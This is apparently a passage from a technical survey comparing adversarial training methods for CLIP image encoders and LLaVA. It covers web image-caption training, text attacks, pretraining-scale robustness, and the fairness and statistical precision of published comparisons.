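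Among methods that stay close to the original model, only AGFT has higher robust accuracy than TeCoA on both ImageNet and the other datasets. It still trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and γ controls the balance. With s at 100, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 raises average clean accuracy from 61.0% to 63.2% but reduces robust accuracy from 45.1% to 33.3%. FARE's learning rate controls a similar trade-off. On ViT-B/32 with a training budget of 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues found that a tenfold higher rate raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but cut clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate to avoid losing too much of the original CLIP's accuracy on those other datasets.

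## Adversarial training on image-caption pairs and at pretraining scale

CLIP learned from web images and their captions, but most of the methods described so far fine-tune it on ImageNet or a smaller classification dataset. Some researchers blame this mismatch for much of the accuracy that fine-tuned models lose, so they train on adversarial image-text pairs instead. AdvFLYP, published in April 2026, fine-tunes CLIP on a million such pairs. ΔCLIP, from January 2025, trains on several billion adversarial images over the whole of pretraining.

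### One prompt for many images

TeCoA pulls all of the roughly 1,300 training images in each ImageNet class toward the embedding of a single sentence, such as "a photo of a beagle". Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this can damage the image encoder because CLIP's pretraining matched each image with its own text. Unlike TeCoA's loss, a loss that uses individual captions rewards the encoder for distinguishing a beagle on a sofa from a beagle in the snow.

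They first fine-tuned CLIP without attacks, once on 100,000 ImageNet images and once on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web. Average accuracy on 14 other datasets was 62.0% for the original model, 62.1% after training on web pairs and 60.5% after training on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy from training on ImageNet is small on average but reaches about six points on Food101 and StanfordCars. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 59.8% to 67.2%.

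### AdvFLYP: pretraining resumed on attacked images

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so Xing and colleagues sampled one million pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and their texts. For a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between attacked image i and text j. AdvFLYP's loss is CLIP's original contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

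The first logarithm compares image i with every text in the batch, and the second compares text i with every image. Because of the second term, changing one image also affects how well the other images match their texts. PGD therefore has to alter all the images in a batch together, whereas TeCoA's attack can treat each image separately.

A regularized version adds two penalties:

- The logit penalty is PMG-AFT's pair of KL terms, with the batch's texts as the class list.
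- The feature penalty makes the same two comparisons, with the original model and with the clean image, but measures the distance between embeddings scaled to length 1.

Without the logit or feature penalty, AdvFLYP scores 54.3% on clean images and 34.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over the 14 datasets. The logit penalty alone raises robust accuracy to 37.4% and slightly lowers clean accuracy. The feature penalty alone raises clean accuracy to 57.5% and leaves robustness almost unchanged. Xing and colleagues suspect that attacks on noisy web pairs distort embeddings more than attacks on class names do, which would explain why the feature penalty helps TeCoA much less.

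They trained ViT-B/32 with two PGD steps at 1/255 and retrained the competing methods on ImageNet. The table gives percentages averaged over the 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 35.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 36.0 |
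| AdvFLYP, regularized | 55.8 | 39.2 |

The regularized version has the best robust accuracy, and of the fine-tuned models, only FARE has higher clean accuracy. But this FARE model may be weak, since Schlarmann and colleagues found FARE and TeCoA almost equally robust at this budget.

AdvFLYP's advantage varies with the kind of image. On StanfordCars, the regularized version scores 26.9% under PGD, against 17.8% for PMG-AFT. On OxfordPets it trails TGA-ZSR by 12 points, probably because ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, which prepares a model well for pets. On ImageNet itself, PMG-AFT leads 39.4% to 31.2%, but AdvFLYP leads by 0.3 to 1.5 points on four datasets that show ImageNet's classes as sketches, artworks or unusual photographs.

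Batch size matters more for AdvFLYP than for TeCoA because AdvFLYP uses the other pairs in the batch as the wrong answers. Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results. Batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, although larger batches usually help contrastive training. Xing and colleagues suggest that PGD is less able to find good joint changes for a larger batch, so the model trains on easier images. More PGD steps at the larger sizes would have tested this. The drop may also occur because quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of weight updates per pass through the data to a quarter.

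Updating the text encoder as well lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy by two points. Xing and colleagues infer that the extra training distorts the text embeddings for no benefit, since the attack changes only images.

### Individual texts matter more than the loss

AdvFLYP differs from PMG-AFT in its images, texts and loss, but the effect of each can be estimated from further runs. All the models in the table were trained with the logit penalty, and robust accuracy is averaged over the 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

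| Training images | Training texts | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names | cross-entropy | 33.9 |
| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | 33.3 |
| ImageNet | generated captions | contrastive | 36.9 |
| Web | web texts | contrastive | 37.7 |

The contrastive loss brings no improvement when the texts are still class names. It suits such data poorly because a random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and the loss treats these identical texts as wrong answers for each other's images. Captions written by a vision-language model raise robust accuracy by 3.6 points. Switching from captioned ImageNet images to web pairs adds only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The last two models also have the feature penalty, but it made no difference when Xing and colleagues added it to the model in the first row.

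The gain from captions is similar to the 2.5 points that Waseda and colleagues measured for QT-AFT at 4/255. It is smaller in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, which adds a caption loss to FARE's loss and trains all the methods on COCO photographs. For an attacked image with embedding u, the added loss is

max( cos(u, t_neg) − cos(u, t_pos) + 0.2, 0 )

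where t_pos is the image's own caption and t_neg is the most similar of the other captions in the batch. Choosing the least similar caption instead left a robust accuracy of 0.2%, since the original model already separates such captions easily and the loss has little to correct. At 2/255, FARE's loss alone gives an average zero-shot robust accuracy of 37.7% over 11 datasets, the caption loss alone 33.7% and the two together 38.9%. Clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower with both losses than with FARE's alone.

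Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that replacing the captions with category labels lowers performance by 12.4 points. But the averages for the labeled version are identical to those of their PMG-AFT model on all three kinds of task, so they may have used that model instead of changing only the text.

### Training against altered text

AdvFLYP changes only images, but an attacker may also be able to change the text. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) combines PGD on the image with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to replace the words where a change does the most damage. In "This is a photo of a beagle", it mostly replaces the class name. The attack is more effective when there are more classes to choose from. It reduces the original CLIP's accuracy to 79.7% on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% on ImageNet.

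Their method, multimodal contrastive adversarial training (MMCoA), minimizes a weighted sum of two losses,

L = γ₁ · L(attacked images, clean texts) + γ₂ · L(clean images, attacked texts)

and aims to make both encoders robust. No term pairs an attacked image with an attacked text. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset in the following comparison, which gives accuracy in percent after attacks on the image, the text or both.

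| Dataset | TeCoA: image | TeCoA: text | TeCoA: both | MMCoA: image | MMCoA: text | MMCoA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 79.5 | 84.6 | 96.2 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.0 | 25.1 | 19.8 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

MMCoA is much more robust when the attack includes text. It also withstands image-only attacks better than a model trained only on attacked images, as Zhou and colleagues emphasize, but only on two of the four datasets.

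Little of the gain carries over to unfamiliar datasets. Models trained on ImageNet average 20.5% accuracy under the joint attack with TeCoA and 21.9% with MMCoA over the 14 other datasets. MMCoA may partly teach the model which replacements BERT-Attack chooses for ImageNet's class names, which would help little with aircraft types or textures.

Attacks on text are also harder to interpret than attacks on pixels. A beagle is still recognizable after a pixel change of 1/255, but replacing the word "beagle" can change the meaning of a sentence. If the new sentence no longer describes the photograph, a model is right not to match them. In zero-shot classification, the developer normally writes the class list, so an attacker would need access to that list to change the text.

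The threat is more realistic in retrieval, where a system searches for the text that fits an image or the image that fits a text. For such tasks, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen's one-to-many method (WACV 2026) trains on joint changes to images and texts. They report better robustness than with defenses that cover only images. They also argue that training on one caption per image limits the benefit, because many captions can describe the same picture. Their method therefore adds captions and images, which they find most useful when the new pairs match well and are varied without straying far from the original data.

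### ΔCLIP: attacked images from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, argue that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to that dataset, so they trained a new image encoder on attacked images from the start. They took their data from DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion image-text pairs, and mixed the original texts with machine-written captions in equal parts. They first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it, then trained the image encoder in three stages with CLIP's contrastive loss and a captioning loss.

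| Stage | Image width in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Training images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Small images keep the compute needed for the long first stage manageable. The encoder, ViT-H/14, divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so it processes 64 patches per image in stage 1 and 576 in stage 3.

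Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a cluster of 256 of Google's machine-learning chips. FARE, by comparison, processes about 2.6 million images at 224 pixels, with ten attack steps each. ΔCLIP does about 260 times as much work as FARE, counting work as images times patches per image times passes through the encoder. Its ViT-H/14 also has about twice as many weights as FARE's ViT-L/14, so it needs roughly 500 times as much computation in total. Since FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, ΔCLIP needs about as much as training CLIP again, not counting the separate training of ΔCLIP's text encoder.

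Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with the published TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ models under APGD with two losses, attacking 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Dataset | TeCoA⁴, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴, 4/255 | FARE⁴, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| StanfordCars | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
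| Flowers102 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| FGVCAircraft | 11.8 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| OxfordPets | 76.1 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP's claimed robustness gain of about 20% on ImageNet is in percentage points. It leads TeCoA⁴ by 17.5 points and FARE⁴ by 24.6, even though those models trained on ImageNet and ΔCLIP did not. On StanfordCars, its robust accuracy of 88.0% is 6.9 times FARE⁴'s 12.7%. The exception is EuroSAT, where ΔCLIP has the lowest robust accuracy of the three, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

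Part of ΔCLIP's advantage on cars is unrelated to adversarial training. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M without adversarial training, classifies 89.6% of clean StanfordCars images correctly, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size. Training on public web collections seems to help particularly with recognizing car models, and FARE⁴ starts from OpenAI's weaker model. But clean accuracy can't explain why ΔCLIP loses only four points under attack on this dataset while FARE⁴ loses 51.

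ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder and larger input images than FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴, and its final training stage uses twice their budget. The comparison shows that the whole recipe works very well, but not how much each part contributes.

### Adversarial training inside LLaVA

Wang, Xie and colleagues put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and call the result ΔLLaVA. For Δ²LLaVA, they also attack the images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to follow requests about pictures. PGD changes the image to make the model predict the wrong next words, and the model is trained to predict the correct ones anyway. As with FARE⁴, the last numeral in Δ²LLaVA⁴ and Δ²LLaVA⁸ gives the training budget. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions on COCO and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2.

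| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

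Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds much less, except on VQAv2 at 8/255, where Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 11 points higher than ΔLLaVA, though it scores five points lower on clean images. The tuning also helps against attacks that try to make the model output a chosen text. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE⁴, 20% against Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% (only two of 60) against Δ²LLaVA⁸.

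The encoder must already be robust for this second round of training to work. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP encoder, the model broke down completely. Malik, Naseer and Khan found the same in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). Adversarial instruction tuning of an ordinary LLaVA reduced its average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave it no robustness under their strongest attack.

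Malik and colleagues tested AdvXL encoders, which come from earlier work by some of ΔCLIP's developers, rather than ΔCLIP itself. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H were trained on attacked web image-text pairs, and AdvXL-H had further adversarial training on ImageNet's classes. The table gives averages over two captioning tasks and four question-answering tasks. Both the single attack and the ensemble are at 8/255. The single attack is one APGD run against one reference caption or answer. The ensemble uses several references and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

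| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, single | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, single | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

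The single attack understates some differences between models. On question answering, FARE⁴ and AdvXL-H are level under the single attack but seven points apart under the ensemble. On the same task, adversarial instruction tuning gains only 1.5 points under the single attack, compared with 4.3 under the ensemble.

An earlier stage of LLaVA's training fits a projection layer between the image encoder and the language model. Attacking images in that stage too changed the ensemble results from 43.5 to 42.0 on captions and from 30.2% to 30.7% on questions, which hardly justifies the extra computation. Updating the image encoder during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the caption score more, to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues also updated the image encoder but still gained robustness, perhaps because they set its learning rate to a twentieth of the rate for the rest of the model.

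### Model size, data and the number of attacked images

Malik and colleagues help separate causes that are mixed together in ΔCLIP. They compared AdvXLCLIP-L with FARE⁴, whose encoder has the same architecture, and retrained FARE⁴ with 336-pixel images to match the resolution of their LLaVA setup. AdvXLCLIP-L still leads by 28.5 points on captions under the ensemble attack. AdvXLCLIP-H, which is about twice as large, scores only 2.7 points higher. Model size therefore explains little of the advantage in this setting, and probably not most of ΔCLIP's either.

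Training on class labels after adversarial pretraining appears to be harmful. AdvXL-H, which had extra training on ImageNet, scores 11 points lower than AdvXLCLIP-H on captions under the ensemble attack and 17 points lower on clean images. This fits Xing and colleagues' argument, although training on class names may harm captioning more than classification.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining must include text and that scale with images alone is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is a ViT-B/16 classifier that performed worse than FARE⁴. But that model is small and was trained only on ImageNet, so it lacks scale as well as text. An encoder trained on billions of adversarially perturbed images without captions would be a better test.

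The amount of data matters in AdvFLYP. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 37.7% to 31.8%, which is below PMG-AFT's result on ImageNet. This six-point drop is larger than the effect of captions and much larger than the effect of web images. A larger sample is also more varied, so the result does not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

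The same problem is far greater for ΔCLIP, which processed about 2,000 times as many attacked images as FARE and drew them from a much more varied collection. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP only with versions of FARE and TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet. FARE needs neither labels nor captions, so it could also be run on a large set of web images, which would show how much of ΔCLIP's lead depends on text and on training from scratch.

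## Whether methods are compared on equal terms

Nearly every new method for making CLIP robust is reported to beat TeCoA and a few other methods, but the experiments behind these comparisons differ a great deal. The following table lists the main settings that the developers of seven methods used for their own models, with a dash where a value is missing.

| Method | Encoder | Training set | Training ε | PGD steps | Epochs | Optimizer | Test ε | Test attacks | Test images per dataset |
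|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 2 | 10 | SGD | 1/255 | APGD, untargeted DLR | – |
| PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 2 | 10 | – | 1/255 | PGD-10, AutoAttack | – |
| TGA-ZSR | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 2 | – | SGD | 1/255 | PGD-100, CW, AutoAttack | all |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, no labels | 2/255 or 4/255 | 10 | 2 | AdamW | 2/255, 4/255 | APGD, cross-entropy and targeted DLR | 1,000 |
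| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with captions | 4/255 | 10 | 2 | AdamW | 4/255 | AutoAttack, cross-entropy and DLR only | 1,000 |
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs | 1/255 | 2 | until 10 pass without improvement | – | 1/255 | PGD-10, CW-10, AutoAttack | all |
| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 4/255, then 8/255 | 2 to 4 | 5.76 billion images in total | – | 4/255 | APGD, two losses | 1,000 |

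The "all" entries are inferred from the DTD accuracies that the TGA-ZSR and AdvFLYP papers report for their baselines. These accuracies are multiples of 1/1,880, and DTD's test set has 1,880 images.

Most of these choices have practical reasons. Yu and colleagues followed the protocol of earlier work. Training TGA-ZSR took them three to four hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Waseda and colleagues needed ten hours on a data-center chip to train ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and six days on four such chips for ViT-L/14. They tested only 1,000 images per dataset because AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ViT-L/14 because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use it. Xing and colleagues used only a million web pairs to stay close to the size of ImageNet's training set.

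### TeCoA's scores in different papers

When TeCoA is used as a baseline, its scores depend a lot on the evaluation protocol. In the next table, each model's test budget equals its training budget. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack or, for Schlarmann and Waseda, under APGD with two losses.

| Tested by | Encoder | Training set | ε | Datasets averaged | PGD | AutoAttack or APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
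| PMG-AFT's developers | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 16 | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 16 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 15 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 14 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Cui and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 15 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 13 | – | 38.2 |
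| Waseda and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 16 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 12 | – | 25.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 13 | – | 31.9 |

With the same encoder and budget, TeCoA's robust accuracy ranges from 10% to 38%. Much of this variation comes from the training set. On the 13 test datasets that the papers by Yu and Xing share, TeCoA averages 25.1% under AutoAttack after training on Tiny-ImageNet and 34.4% after training on ImageNet. On OxfordPets, the figures are 34.8% and 60.0%. The published averages, 26.6% and 32.2%, understate the difference because each includes other datasets. Yu's includes Tiny-ImageNet, the training set, and PCAM, which has only two classes, and both raise the average. Xing's includes Country211, where the task is to identify the country where a photograph was taken, and TeCoA's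 score of 2.6% on it lowers the average.

The two ViT-L/14 results differ by seven points almost entirely because the groups tested on different datasets. Waseda and colleagues used public weights for this model, apparently those of the TeCoA⁴ model that Schlarmann and colleagues had trained. On the ten datasets that both groups tested, the averages are 27.4% and 27.8%. The average is 45.7% on the three datasets that only Schlarmann used and 12.9% on the two that only Waseda used. Waseda and colleagues, who computed their attacks with 32-bit numbers, warn that attacks computed with 16-bit numbers are much weaker. If the two groups did differ in precision, it had little effect on the results for this model.

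The PMG-AFT paper and Yu and colleagues report results for TeCoA that are within about a point of each other under PGD but 16 points apart under AutoAttack. Their results for PMG-AFT also differ, with 17.9% in the PMG-AFT paper and 30.8% in Yu's. The similar PGD results suggest that the trained models are much alike, so the two groups probably ran AutoAttack differently.

A baseline's score can vary even within one paper. Yu and colleagues report 28.1% under PGD for TeCoA, 28.8% for a second baseline they call adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss, and 29.5% for their own method reduced to its classification loss, which is the same as TeCoA's loss. On Tiny-ImageNet itself, TeCoA scores 37.6% and the second baseline scores 51.6%.

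### Retuning TeCoA

The original TeCoA recipe used two PGD steps, ten epochs and the SGD optimizer. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with ten steps, two epochs and AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's update. They kept ViT-B/32, ImageNet and the budget of 1/255. The table compares their model with the original weights.

| Recipe | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 1/255 | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
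|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 9.8 |
| Retuned | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |

The new recipe is far better on ImageNet and somewhat better on clean images from other datasets. The original TeCoA was less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs than CLIP before fine-tuning (62.2%), even though it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Both recipes use 20 attack steps on each training image, but the new one makes a fifth as many weight updates.

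On unfamiliar datasets, the retuned TeCoA model improves on the original only in clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is the same at 1/255 and slightly lower at the larger budgets, although Schlarmann and colleagues also call the retuned model clearly better at generalizing. A weak TeCoA recipe therefore can't explain why newer methods are more robust on such datasets, at least with ViT-B/32 at this budget. It could easily explain part of any lead in clean accuracy. In the same experiment, FARE's clean accuracy is 60.5%, 10.2 points above the original TeCoA but only 7.4 points above the retuned one.

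The retuned recipe may still not be TeCoA's best. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay in experiments with FARE's loss, then applied them to TeCoA. They ran those experiments on ViT-B/32 because a search on ViT-L/14 would have taken too much compute. They used ten attack steps because, although two or three are known to suffice in training runs of 300 epochs, they suspected that a short run needs stronger attacks.

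Waseda and colleagues adopted the new recipe for TeCoA after confirming that it worked better. For PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR they kept the published settings, which the methods' developers had tuned for Tiny-ImageNet. This is common practice and protects against the charge of tampering with a rival method. But at 4/255 on ImageNet it left TGA-ZSR with a robust accuracy of 10.3%, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to the change of dataset. The same row also gives TGA-ZSR a clean accuracy of 15.1% on Caltech101, while their other tests of the method give about 79%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how TGA-ZSR would perform at this budget with suitable settings.

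### TGA-ZSR's lead over FARE

Yu and colleagues present TGA-ZSR as 23.84 points more robust than FARE. Under 100-step PGD at 1/255, TGA-ZSR averages 42.09% accuracy over 16 datasets and FARE averages 18.25%.

Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR's lead over FARE shrinks to 11.1 points. TGA-ZSR scores 30.9%, lower than under PGD, while FARE scores 19.8%, slightly higher than under PGD. Yu and colleagues chose a different β for TGA-ZSR in the AutoAttack test.

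Yu and colleagues also trained FARE under conditions far from those its developers chose. Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, trained it on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the methods in their comparison on Tiny-ImageNet. They describe their own training attack as two steps at 1/255 and don't give a separate budget for FARE. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with FARE at 1/255, its robust accuracy over 13 datasets was 38.0%, about twice what Yu and colleagues found, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

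The two averages cover different datasets, but TeCoA's scores can be used to make a rough correction. TeCoA scores 11.6 points lower in Yu's AutoAttack test than in Schlarmann's experiment, while FARE scores 18.2 points lower. If FARE had lost only as much as TeCoA, it would have scored about 26% in Yu's test, and TGA-ZSR's lead would be four or five points. Xing and colleagues retrained the baselines on ImageNet itself for the AdvFLYP paper, and FARE's score again dropped much more than TeCoA's, by 17 points compared with six. This suggests that something other than the training images lowers FARE's score.

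One possible cause is the two-step attack, if both groups also used it for FARE. At the start of training, FARE's loss on an unaltered image is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. The attack's first step therefore gets its direction entirely from the random starting point, and only one step remains to improve on it. TeCoA's loss doesn't have this problem.

Tiny-ImageNet also matters for how other methods rank. It has 500 training images for each of its 200 classes, stored at 64 by 64 pixels, and enlarging them to CLIP's 224 by 224 adds no detail. On this dataset, TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 9.58 points under PGD. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 random classes of ImageNet, and the lead fell to 0.8 points. Cui and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and found PMG-AFT ahead on the other datasets. Xing and colleagues also trained on ImageNet and found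 TGA-ZSR two points ahead under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced their TGA-ZSR model's accuracy to 0.1%.

### How much a sample of 1,000 images can show

A robust accuracy measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share of images that withstand the attack. For p = 0.35 and n = 1,000, this is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is about ±3 points. An average over 14 such datasets is more precise because errors on separate datasets partly cancel. Its interval is 3/√14, or about ±0.8 points.

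Two tests of what appears to be the same TeCoA ViT-L/14 model share ten datasets. Their results on each dataset differ by two points on average, but in both directions, so the averages over all ten differ by only 0.4 points. The largest difference is on OxfordPets, with 50.8% in one test and 55.2% in the other. The individual differences are a little larger than sampling alone would produce, probably because the image processing and prompts also differed.

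Comparing two models adds their errors together if each is tested on its own random sample. For two averages like those above, the interval for the difference is about ±1.1 points. Testing both models on the same images narrows it. Some photographs are easy and others hard for any model, and with a shared sample an unusually easy selection raises both scores and leaves the difference alone. What counts is only the images on which the models disagree. If model A alone is correct on a share b of the images and model B alone on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

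√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose model A withstands the attack on 35% of 1,000 images and model B on 33%. If each model is tested on a separate sample, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference is ±4.2 points. If both are tested on the same images, and only A is correct on 60 of them and only B on 40, the interval narrows to ±2.0 points, which comes close to showing a real difference. For the average difference over 14 such datasets, the interval would be about ±0.5 points.

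Readers can't do this calculation from the published tables, which give total accuracies but not the number of images on which two models disagree. Releasing the results for each image would let them do it and would take very little work.

By this standard, FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 could be chance. The interval is about ±1 point without pairing, and pairing would have to halve it to make the lead convincing. FARE⁴'s 3.6-point lead at 2/255 is well outside the interval with or without pairing. AdvFLYP's 3.9-point lead over PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, measured on complete test sets, and ΔCLIP's 24.6-point lead over FARE⁴ on ImageNet are also well outside it.

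Using captions instead of class names improves QT-AFT by 2.5 points across 16 datasets. Captions do better on 14 of them and tie on the other two, which makes the gain more credible because chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result. However, each model was trained only once.

Some samples behind that comparison seem to be much smaller than 1,000. In the AutoAttack experiments with ViT-B/16, the 13 different clean and robust percentages for QT-AFT and its variants on DTD are all multiples of 1/96 after rounding, unlike those for TeCoA and FARE. This would be very unlikely unless the QT-AFT models were tested on 96 DTD images. The six-point gain on DTD from removing the captions' nouns would then be a rise from 14 correct answers to 20, with a confidence interval of about ±11 points if the two results are treated as independent.

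These intervals describe uncertainty about a fixed list of datasets. Judging whether a method would also lead on other datasets requires considering how much its lead varies from one dataset to the next. FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 ranges from −4.5 points on OxfordPets to +6.2 on PCAM. Treating the 13 datasets as a random sample of possible tasks gives an interval of ±2.0 points around the half-point average lead at 4/255 and ±2.3 around the 3.6-point lead at 2/255. Only the interval at 2/255 excludes zero. But researchers don't choose datasets at random, so the calculation is only a guide.

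### What goes into an average

All these papers weight every dataset equally. PCAM, which distorted the comparison between FARE and QT-AFT, therefore counts as much as StanfordCars, which has 196 classes and where random guessing is about 0.5% accurate.

Yu and colleagues include their training dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, in the average, though they acknowledge that it is not a strict zero-shot test. Excluding it makes little difference to large leads, such as TGA-ZSR's advantage over FARE under PGD, which falls from 23.8 to 22.8 points. But under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by only 30.86% to 30.78%, and excluding Tiny-ImageNet puts PMG-AFT ahead, by 29.9% to 29.6%.

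PCAM has a similar effect when the models train on 100 ImageNet classes. TGA-ZSR then leads PMG-AFT by 0.8 points on average across all 16 datasets, but on PCAM it scores 37.1% to PMG-AFT's 17.9%. Across the other 15 datasets, PMG-AFT leads by 0.4 points on average.

Some researchers also disagree about which datasets count as unfamiliar. Schlarmann and colleagues include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which show ImageNet's classes as artworks and sketches, among their 13 zero-shot datasets. Xing and colleagues report such variants separately because the baselines have already trained on the class names. Reporting them separately is more informative, since TeCoA is trained to distinguish those same names.

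### Tuning on the test datasets

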